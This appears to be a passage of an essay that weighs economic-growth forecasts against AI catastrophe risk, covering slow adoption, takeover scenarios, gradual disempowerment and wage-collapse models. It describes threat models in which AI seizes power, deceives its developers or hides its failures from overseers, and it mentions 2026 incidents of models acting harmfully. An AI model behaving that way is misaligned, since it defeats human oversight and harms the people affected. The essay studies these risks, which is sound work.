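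### How slow adoption could give time to correct errors

Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it rather than when companies develop it. An organisation will usually try a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would then switch it off and have it redesigned, long before anybody put a similar system in charge of a factory. If adoption takes decades, engineers and regulators can respond to many small failures like this before much depends on the system.

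They also rely on methods of control that don't require an AI system to have good intentions. A company can limit the system's access to what its job requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs. They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work. Like Karl, they expect businesses to want controllable AI anyway, with regulation to fill the gaps. For example, the cautious self-driving car company Waymo did well, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence.

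But people can correct errors only if they notice them and can tell what caused them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently from cars. People blame the manufacturer within hours of a car crash, but researchers are still arguing about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Gradual disempowerment would probably resemble the harms of social media more than a car crash, so decades of slow adoption might pass without anyone correcting it.

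As with the million bookkeeping jobs, trials on minor work can't rule out a system that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers have the advantage because they can inspect a model's internal workings and use other AI to catch deception. They may be right, but safety would then depend much more on those checks than on slow adoption.

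In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate the probability of catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk could be zero and that research might find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They think p(doom) estimates have no solid basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. If AI is a normal technology, they worry far more about inequality, job losses and concentrated power, which they consider extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

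### Does small growth mean small risk?

How reassuring slow adoption is depends on how the harm would happen. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 10%, with eight percentage points from AI running so much of the economy and government that people lose control, and two from a single dangerous system. If she accepts an argument for slow adoption and cuts the first part by three quarters, her total falls to 4%. If the first part were two points and the second eight, the same cut would only lower her total to 8.5%.

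Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap. They don't infer small risk from small growth, so a reader can accept one argument and reject the other. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agrees in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks its dangers in cyberattacks and biology could justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

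The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply published in May 2026, concedes critics' main point that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses AI incidents in 2026, including a breach of an Australian government health portal. That breach is very far from an existential catastrophe, but such an attack doesn't depend on how many firms have reorganised around AI.

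Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over restricting AI models. They argue that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay misuse only briefly. In cybersecurity, programs that search for software flaws automatically have been "superhuman" for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them too, with better access to their own systems than attackers had, and software became safer. Against biological attacks, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, since an attacker needs more than information.

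The argument is persuasive about attacks that defenders can anticipate and block, but it depends on somebody paying for the defence. Narayanan and Kapoor say that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly protected, that the transition won't be smooth by default, and that the US government has done little so far. Someone who agrees with them about resilience but doubts that governments will build it should be less calm than they are. Their 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, which a few governments could adopt without waiting for the rest of the economy.

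The case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* is harder to defend when AI is used inside the company that develops it. A developer can put a new model to work on its own research as soon as it runs, without having to persuade customers or satisfy a regulator. If that work led to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a dangerous system could exist while GDP was still growing at 2%. In the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the blogger Scott Alexander treats this as a central point of disagreement and is surprised that the paper barely discussed it.

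Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the important limits lie outside the laboratory. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where a self-improving AI would still have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. He also notes that "recursive self-improvement" could mean little more than automatically testing small adjustments. These are good reasons to doubt that self-improving AI would quickly transform the economy, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would be dangerous, since it wouldn't have to wait for trials before breaking into a computer network. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety therefore depends on people refusing to give AI systems power and on those systems being unable to take it.

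They say in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be mistaken if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and Narayanan said in July 2026 that the framework holds "unless and until" something like that happens. In *At a glance*, an annotated list of their writing, they summarise an August 2026 essay as finding that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, but they describe the evidence as early and drawn from two case studies.

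## The case for alarm: growth as a sign of AI that can replace people

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for calm depends on people refusing to give AI systems power. Many of those who worry most about AI think an economy can't grow explosively unless people give those systems a great deal of power. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Explosive growth requires AI that can do nearly all human work, including research.
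2. AI that can do all that work can also make plans, acquire resources and act without people.
3. Its goals may not match ours.
4. The worlds with the largest economic gains are therefore also the ones with the greatest danger.

Ruth, the hypothetical pessimist who put p(doom) at 30% with transformative growth and 5% without it, reasons this way.

Growiec and Prettner explain the economics behind the first claim. A country can keep adding computers and robots, but it can't add human minds as fast. If some essential work still needs people, the shortage of people limits output however many machines there are. If AI can do all of it, output can grow about as fast as the stock of machines, which they expect to grow 20–30% a year, the historical pace of progress in computing. Fully automating research would be enough for this, even if people still did other work. Many AI researchers expect something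 similar. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

Growiec and Prettner think explosive growth requires an AI takeover because they count management, politics and military command as work too. They use "takeover" broadly, to include people voluntarily letting AI make decisions in order to cut costs or keep up with rivals. A bank that lets AI approve every loan because its staff are too slow has taken a small step towards takeover in this sense. AI is also in charge in their best outcome, where everyone becomes enormously rich. On their account, explosive growth would be strong evidence that people had stopped making the important decisions, but much weaker evidence that AI had turned against them.

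The danger then depends on the AI's goals. Growiec and Prettner give several reasons to expect these to differ from people's goals. People can't state exactly what they value, so developers have to train AI on imperfect substitutes. An AI can achieve almost any open-ended goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off. And once AI makes the decisions, nobody can correct a mistake. These are reasons for worry, but they don't show how likely misaligned goals are. When Growiec and Prettner build illustrative scenarios to match well-known experts' p(doom) figures, the chance of misaligned goals after a takeover ranges from 1% to 100%.

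### Why growth became part of the definition

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained what Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker about to make AI risk a major priority, meant by "transformative AI". He wanted to know how large AI's effects could be, so he defined the term by comparison with the most important changes he could think of, the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

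Karnofsky's more detailed definition didn't include a growth rate. AI would count as transformative if it could do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in 2016, unaided and at a similar cost to human workers. It would also count if it could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that transformed the world. He also included surveillance and autonomous weapons if they became the main cause of such a transition.

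Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's, gave a numerical definition of transformative AI in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview. Cotra defined it as software that makes growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Annual growth would rise from about 2.8% to about 32%. Cotra wanted to identify AI that could be "intensely good or intensely bad" without first settling whether it would be one program or many, or whether it could love, and people who disagree about those questions can still observe that the economy has doubled.

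Cotra accepted that the definition gives little idea of what the AI would look like. Karnofsky later wrote more concretely, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, about AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

Defining AI by its effects makes it easy to assume, without argument, that it is dangerous. Karnofsky explicitly allowed for transformative AI that lacks many human abilities. A set of excellent but narrow scientific tools might qualify, and it's not obvious that such tools could take over. Concluding that transformative AI is likely to escape control still requires the argument about planning and goals.

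The definition also doesn't require growth to have accelerated yet. Cotra's tenfold acceleration, as quoted in Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. An AI system could therefore be transformative while it was still in a laboratory and the economy was growing at 2%.

### What the most alarmed writers expect

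Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default (Hiscott, 2025, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*). They don't find useful, obedient AI very reassuring. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI that mostly does what people want during training may not do so at all once it is more capable. The book compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, but their descendants used their intelligence to invent contraception.

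If that is right, a boom built on helpful AI would be poor evidence of safety, because it would come from systems less capable than the ones feared to be dangerous. A reviewer in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The evolution analogy mainly addresses the first question. Developers can inspect a model and retrain it when they dislike what they find, which natural selection couldn't do, so the analogy seems to be better evidence that the problem can occur than that it almost certainly will.

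The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, makes its case through detailed scenarios. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 the group released *AI 2040*, a recommendation rather than a prediction. In that scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

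The slower path still includes enormous growth. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), interviewing Kokotajlo, describe GDP growth of about 85% by 2032–33, with governments limiting the economy to one doubling a year. Only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Kokotajlo puts the chance of "total catastrophe" at roughly 15% even if this plan goes ahead, but doesn't specify a time frame. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions.

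One of the best-known pessimists thinks a world with explosive growth could be considerably safer than our current path if countries stop at AI about as capable as top human experts, publish their research and spend years on alignment. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". He treats growth as something people get to enjoy if they avoid the risks.

The group's forecasts don't depend on GDP either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI has progressed at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. They also forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI now makes programmers at these companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that a company reaches this milestone at a 20-fold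 speed-up. On these guesses, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026.

The starting figure is uncertain. In one study, the research organisation METR found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, but thought this was too low. Starting from 1.2 and keeping the other guesses would delay the milestone by about a year. A longer doubling time could delay it much more. All three forecasters also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

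### Catastrophe before the boom

People who are equally afraid of AI can expect very different rates of economic growth before a catastrophe. In a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether AI would transform the economy before it became able to end the world. Christiano expected fairly smooth change, and proposed testing this by whether world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which would give some warning to anyone following the statistics.

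In Yudkowsky's main scenario, the economy keeps growing by about 5% a year, without a boom, until "everybody falls over dead". He thought regulation and habit would keep AI from raising GDP much. For instance, scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly speed up vaccination. Self-driving cars would still need permission to use the roads. He argued that an AI that could get around these obstacles could also do something far worse than raise GDP.

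Kokotajlo makes a more cautious version of the argument. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk, and thinks it could easily come years before growth accelerates. Replacing workers across the economy requires AI that is cheaper than they are, but a single system advising a political faction could be worth having even if it cost a million dollars a day. Factories also take years to build, while a political or military takeover might be quicker. Rival governments might also keep their best AI for themselves, so that it never reached the market.

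Kokotajlo also offers a historical comparison. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison. He claims that GDP is a noisy guide, and says the point of no return might also come after growth accelerates.

Part of the disagreement is about what an AI would need before it could do without people. If it killed everyone tomorrow, nobody would be left to run the power stations, and it would soon have no electricity. It would do better to wait until robots could run them, and building millions of robots would show up in GDP. The takeover in *AI 2027* comes late, and Lifland discussed the delay in an August interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). GDP would give less warning if an AI needed less ordinary industry, and Yudkowsky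 thinks one might skip the industrial boom by building microscopic machines instead.

Christiano has become more worried about the near future. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". World output hasn't come close to doubling in four years, so he may expect growth to take off very soon, or he may no longer expect a boom before a loss of control.

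For someone who shares Yudkowsky's view, another year of 2% growth is no comfort, because he would expect it whether the catastrophe was one year away or fifty. A year of explosive growth that humanity survives could be good news. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the most advanced AI has goals that will end in catastrophe, and that AI of either kind causes a boom unless it strikes first. If a misaligned AI would strike before the boom 80% of the time, then seeing the boom should lower the chance of misalignment from 50% to about 17%. If it would strike early only 10% of the time, because it needs the robots, the chance falls only to about 47%. How comforting the boom is depends almost entirely on when the catastrophe would come. (Some forecasters do say they would lower their estimates after surviving such growth.)

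### Could growth come without AI that can take over?

A common objection is that a system can do valuable work without having goals of its own. A program that predicts protein shapes can be worth billions without planning anything. The physicist Max Tegmark, who advocates controllable "tool" AI, thinks such systems could bring transformative advances in health care and other fields.

The objection is a good argument against the idea that all economically useful AI is dangerous. It is weaker when applied to AI that can do nearly every job, because many jobs require pursuing an aim for months as circumstances change. But Growiec and Prettner's argument that AI will seek power applies to AI with open-ended goals, and an AI that prepares one company's accounts and then stops may not have such a goal. An AI told to keep increasing the company's profits is closer to what they fear.

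Thousands of specialised systems could also transform the economy together. Cotra accepts this and thinks it might happen before anybody can train a single transformative model. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two imagined economies up to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes human workers and researchers more productive. In "Agent World", AI can replace them, and companies can copy it as needed.

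Across many simulations with different assumptions, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, with a median difference of 2.6 points. Tools alone add only about 0.2 points to normal growth. By 2045, Agent World grows at least 25 points faster than Tool World if AI makes up 90% or more of the research workforce, but the gains are much smaller if AI replaces only part of that workforce.

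These results seem to support the claim that explosive growth requires AI that replaces people, but Sytsma builds much of the difference into the model by assuming that human population growth limits Tool World. The simulations don't test that assumption. The model also assumes that the agents are safe, so it can't be used to judge whether the extra growth would be dangerous.

Sytsma's average for Agent World, where AI can fully replace workers, is a bigger problem for the argument from growth. It is only 4–6% a year, far below any usual threshold for explosive growth. Growth of 5% could therefore accompany the kind of AI that frightens Ruth, so the absence of explosive growth is weak evidence of safety, even though its presence may be a sign of dangerous capability.

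Growiec and Prettner's stronger claim, that explosive growth requires AI to take over the decisions, is also open to doubt. At 30% annual growth, output takes 2.6 years to double, so people might still set the direction every few months and let AI do everything in between. *AI 2040* describes growth faster than 30% while governments still limit what AI companies may do. Human decisions would certainly slow an economy that could otherwise double every week, but it's much less clear that they would keep growth below 30%.

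### Would institutions respond in time?

Yudkowsky doubts that governments and companies would tighten their controls on AI if they saw it gradually becoming powerful. Institutions noticed the COVID emergency but responded in their usual ways. In 2021 he pointed out that regulators were still working at a leisurely pace during the pandemic, and that rich countries had stopped rushing to build vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed.

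A stronger response looks fairly manageable technically. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's group estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare and inspect. Monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one. The politics looks harder, and the group gives its plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

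Institutions also need to see what they are responding to. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much safer to automate them last. If AI spread widely before it could do AI research, voters and officials would have years of experience with it, and growth would probably rise. If it first took over research inside a few companies, outsiders might see very little. His plan is therefore meant to spread AI broadly.

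### Harmful acts before large economic effects

In 2026, developers and outside testers documented AI models taking harmful actions without a person directing each step. Yet in April of that year, Growiec and Prettner wrote that the transformative economic effects of AI were still to come. The incidents are good evidence that AI can do damage before it transforms the economy. They also make it harder to argue that AI systems are only tools, at least when people give them access to computers and a task to complete.

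They are much weaker evidence that a takeover is near. Breaking into a computer system is much easier than defeating every government that might resist, and a model can do harm by pursuing an assigned task recklessly, without any lasting aim of its own. People also found out what had happened and could respond. Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why OpenAI couldn't keep learning from such cases, including an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Kokotajlo answered that the worst failures may stay hidden until it is too late, because a capable misaligned AI would conceal them.

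Kokotajlo is right that investigators can learn only from failures they detect. But if people take bad behaviour to show that AI is dangerous and good behaviour to show that it is hiding something, no test could lower anyone's p(doom). According to 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called their critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". Anyone who raised their estimate because of the 2026 incidents should have been prepared to lower it, at least a little, if careful testers had looked for such behaviour and found none.

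## The case for alarm: an economy that no longer needs workers

Some researchers think that mass job loss, besides being bad in itself, could lead to existential catastrophe. In their view, if AI replaces enough workers, people could permanently lose control of their future even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

### Why governments and companies serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why the economy and the state work reasonably well for people. Part of the answer is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. Another part is that companies and governments have never been able to manage without people. Wages have made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A café owner can sell coffee to customers she doesn't care about because they have money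 to spend, and they have it because somebody else needs their work.

AI could break that connection. A company that replaces its staff with AI saves money, so its rivals have to do the same or lose business. AI works all night, its owner can copy it in minutes, and no minimum wage applies to it. Once young people expect machines to take over an occupation, fewer of them train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate. As wages become a smaller share of national income, what ordinary people want to buy has less influence on what companies make.

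Governments, too, have depended on citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is a large part of why states built schools and extended political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produce and pass on most of what there is to read and watch, that limit might no longer apply to harmful ideas. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and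 a few lines of prompting could then make unrelated models behave like Sydney. This is weak evidence that culture can spread without people, because people found the conversations interesting and shared them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the government to protect people from economic harm, for example by taxing AI and paying everyone an income, only moves the problem from the economy to the state. People would depend on the state for their living even though it no longer needed their taxes. AI companies could also spend some of their profits on lobbying against the payments.

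In the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people stay rich or even get richer, but AI makes more and more of the decisions. In the harsher version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy. A family whose income doubled while rent and electricity prices quadrupled could afford only half as much of either, however fast GDP was growing. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

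Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of this is, and their argument is mostly conceptual. They may also overstate how much being useful protects people. Slave owners depended on their slaves' labour and still treated them terribly. But the owners did have to keep them alive, and Kulveit and colleagues fear people could lose even that minimal protection.

### The comparison with oil states

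*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future AI economy to countries that already get much of their money without needing most of their citizens to work for it. Countries rich in oil or minerals often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse." A ruler who can pay the army out of oil revenue has little financial reason to build schools. Drago and Laine expect AI to create a stronger version of this problem, because oil eventually runs out and people still have to pump it.

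Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country (the OECD's members are mostly rich democracies). Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to supply similar shares elsewhere, they would take that as a sign that the curse had begun.

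Oil states have fared very differently, however. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource revenue per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year. Both were very poor in 1971, and each had a single autocrat for decades. By 2010, deaths of young children had fallen from 159 per thousand births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they face a serious threat of revolt. This doesn't reassure Drago and Laine much, because AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make a revolt hopeless.

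Norway is the most encouraging case. It had a stable democracy and little corruption before it found oil, and its national fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the political form of the curse may exist only in certain periods or places. The United States and Canada industrialised with the help of large resource revenues and remained democracies throughout.

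These cases are good evidence that easy revenue doesn't have to ruin a democracy. They are weaker evidence that a democracy can survive without workers, because no country has yet tried that, and most Norwegians, Americans and Canadians kept working and paying taxes.

It also matters how long people would have to respond. In *The Intelligence Curse*, the original essay behind the series, Drago expected the outcome to become fixed one to five years after AI that does most jobs better and more cheaply than people is widely available. That seems very fast, given that factories took about 40 years to make good use of electricity. If AI adoption were nearly as slow, several elections would take place while most voters still had jobs.

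### How wages could rise and then collapse

Wages might rise even while this is happening. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) explains why. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.) The paper divides all work into small tasks, and machines take over the simplest ones first. Output requires every kind of task, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

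Automation at first makes workers more valuable, because machines take over more of the tasks and people concentrate on the remaining ones, which limit total output. But eventually too few of those tasks are left to occupy everyone. Some people then have to compete with machines at jobs machines can already do, and a worker earns no more than it would cost to use a machine instead.

In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of machinery for every unit of labour, and tasks are very poor substitutes for each other. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, then for each unit of labour

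output = [Φ⁵/10⁴ + (1 − Φ)⁵]^(−1/4)

wage = [output × (1 − Φ)]⁵

These formulas apply until machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, about 91%. Beyond that point, further automation changes neither output nor wages in this example. Setting both at 1 before any automation gives:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
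| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold while machines take over the first 82% of tasks, then fall by about 85% as machines take over the next 9%. Output grows elevenfold from start to end. Someone living through the rise in wages would have good reason to think automation was good for workers, and would be right until shortly before the collapse.

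The example holds the number of machines fixed, but people would build more of them, which makes labour scarcer again as long as some tasks still need people. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, if machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while growth settles at 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a third simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of work but many hard tasks remain, and wages collapse but start to recover around year nine. If there are always enough tasks that machines can't do, wages can rise forever.

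If AI also speeds up invention, everyone's pay could rise, including workers'. Shortages of land or minerals would make things worse for workers by limiting how many machines anyone can usefully build. Korinek and Suh chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as forecasts. But their work shows that decades of rising wages would be poor evidence about what happens when AI can do the last few tasks.

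### Amodei's forecast

The best-known forecast of mass unemployment comes from Dario Amodei. In May 2025, he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He thought a scenario was very possible in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10% a year, the budget is balanced and 20% of people don't have jobs. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he also argued that democracy depends on the leverage ordinary people have from creating economic value.

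Amodei's emphasis has changed several times since then, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in Fortune. In January 2026, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass. In May he was more hopeful, and said that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the other 10% and become ten times as productive. (Employment would then hold up only if customers wanted about ten times as much of the work.) By June he was more worried again. Business Today (2026) quotes him as saying that enduring job loss "may be an intrinsic property of the technology". Fortune (2026) reports that he proposed measures such as a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, in case AI lowers the demand for labour more permanently.

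US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found that AI had not materially raised it. He doesn't expect AI to raise it noticeably by mid-2027. Amodei's forecast could still come true, since it has more than three years left to run, but unemployment would have to more than double to reach even the bottom of his range.

In September 2026, Anthropic's economists published three scenarios for the next four years. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) compares the mildest to the arrival of the internet and describes the most extreme as having no historical precedent. In the extreme scenario, annual growth reaches 15.4% by 2030, but unemployment reaches only 11.9%, near the bottom of Amodei's range. The economists didn't say how likely each scenario was. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030*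 reports that about 10% of survey respondents gave answers that fit the extreme scenario.

### Could people keep power without jobs?

Kulveit and colleagues would expect votes to become less effective once nobody worked, paid taxes or served in the police, even if elections continued. Retired people have political power without jobs, and politicians in many rich countries are very careful about cutting their pensions. But pensioners live in countries where other people still do those things.

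People might also act long before that. Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. All their feedback loops make the problem worse. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, so the mere approach of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict.

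This is probably the best reply to the gradual scenario, because people have the most leverage while employers still need them. A strike is much less effective if AI could replace the strikers next month than if it could replace them in ten years. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that competition between companies and between countries would punish whoever held back. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that people would lose power without a fight, but conflict can also end badly, and he doesn't show that the public would win.

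Another way to protect people is to make them owners of the machines. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages fall back to 1 while output reaches 11, so the owners of machines receive the other 10. If everyone owned an equal share of the machines, each person would have an income of 11, more than the 8.2 they would have had when wages peaked. Someone who owned nothing would have an income of only 1, so the collapse in wages would be a disaster for them.

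Ownership is currently very unequal. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) cite US figures for the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. Wages are more equal partly because each person has only one brain but can own any number of data centres.

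Growiec and colleagues conclude that if AI can do all essential work, the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are those that spread the income from computers, robots and other capital. A government could give every citizen a stake in that capital, or tax capital and pay out a basic income that rises with it. The first option seems safer against the problem of shifted burdens, because a government that wanted to punish its citizens would have to seize their property rather than just stop a payment. But governments have seized property before. Growiec and colleagues also assume that AI's goals match people's.

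Their plan is harder to carry out in a country without AI companies. They note that inequality among a country's own citizens is the same whether AI's earnings go to foreigners or to an AI system that nobody controls. A government can't easily distribute profits that its economy never receives, so voters in a poor country might keep all their power at home and still have little influence over the companies that replaced them as workers.

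Some critics think redistribution doesn't address the underlying cause. Geoffrey Hinton expects rich people to use AI to replace workers, and adds, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes him and argues that companies competing for endless growth are likely to build AI that pursues growth at people's expense. It proposes that economies aim to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits. That would remove one source of pressure to replace people, but a country that made this change alone might still feel compelled to automate its army because its neighbours had.

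Finally, people may prefer humans in some jobs, such as priest or judge, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs". If society reserved enough of these jobs for people, labour could stay scarce and wages could keep rising even when AI could do everything. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want a human teacher, but somebody has to pay her, and a government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to do it. Demand for human work therefore helps most if ordinary people still have money or political power, and it can't easily make up for the loss of both.

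### Which of these outcomes count as doom

Unemployment, inequality and disempowerment can follow one another, but they are different outcomes. Workers who lose their jobs in a bad transition may find new ones. A country can be extremely unequal for generations and still have elections that change its policies. Permanent disempowerment means people no longer have any way to change course, whether or not they are poor.

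| Outcome | Is it human extinction? | Is it an existential catastrophe? | Is it "really, really bad"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% unemployment for five years, then recovery | No | No | Possibly |
| Lasting inequality, with voters still able to change it | No | No | Possibly |
| Comfortable lives, with a permanent loss of influence | No | Yes | Probably |
| Permanent loss of influence, ending in starvation for everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

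The last column, which borrows the wording of Amodei's 25% estimate, is partly guesswork.

The third row is the most contentious. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an existential catastrophe because humanity would have lost the ability to direct its own future. Many people already feel they have almost no influence over the economy, and some might happily give up that ability in exchange for good health and a generous income, but they would have no way to object if the income later stopped.

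Suppose someone thinks there is a 12% chance of permanent human disempowerment by 2100, and that a quarter of those cases would end in extinction by then. Disempowerment adds 12 percentage points to her p(doom) if she counts every existential catastrophe, and 3 if she counts extinction alone.

The remedies also differ. If unemployment reached 10%, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would make expanded unemployment insurance the priority. If AI became a general substitute for human labour, policymakers would also have to consider how fast companies introduced it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats job displacement as a possible step towards gradual loss of control, and concludes that reducing this risk would largely mean managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their needs.

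### What the public fears

Many people worry about jobs and about humanity's survival, but pollsters usually report the two fears separately. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71% of Americans said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, which is a much weaker claim than that it will cause extinction. Both polls came before the public argument about extinction in September 2026.

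These totals don't show whether the same people hold both fears. If both percentages applied to one group of people, between 32% and 61% of them could hold both. No good study seems to measure the overlap or test whether fear of losing work makes people more afraid of extinction. A researcher could test for that effect by giving some participants a credible forecast of mass unemployment, then asking all participants to estimate the probability of human extinction by a fixed date.

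## How growth forecasts and risk estimates go together in forecasting studies

Pollsters rarely ask the same people about the economy and about human extinction. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked the same people about both in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 study for the Forecasting Research Institute. It had only 22 participants, but they spent weeks on their answers and explained them. In 2026, Karger and other researchers asked many more people about AI and growth, but not about catastrophe.

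### From a tournament to a joint search for cruxes

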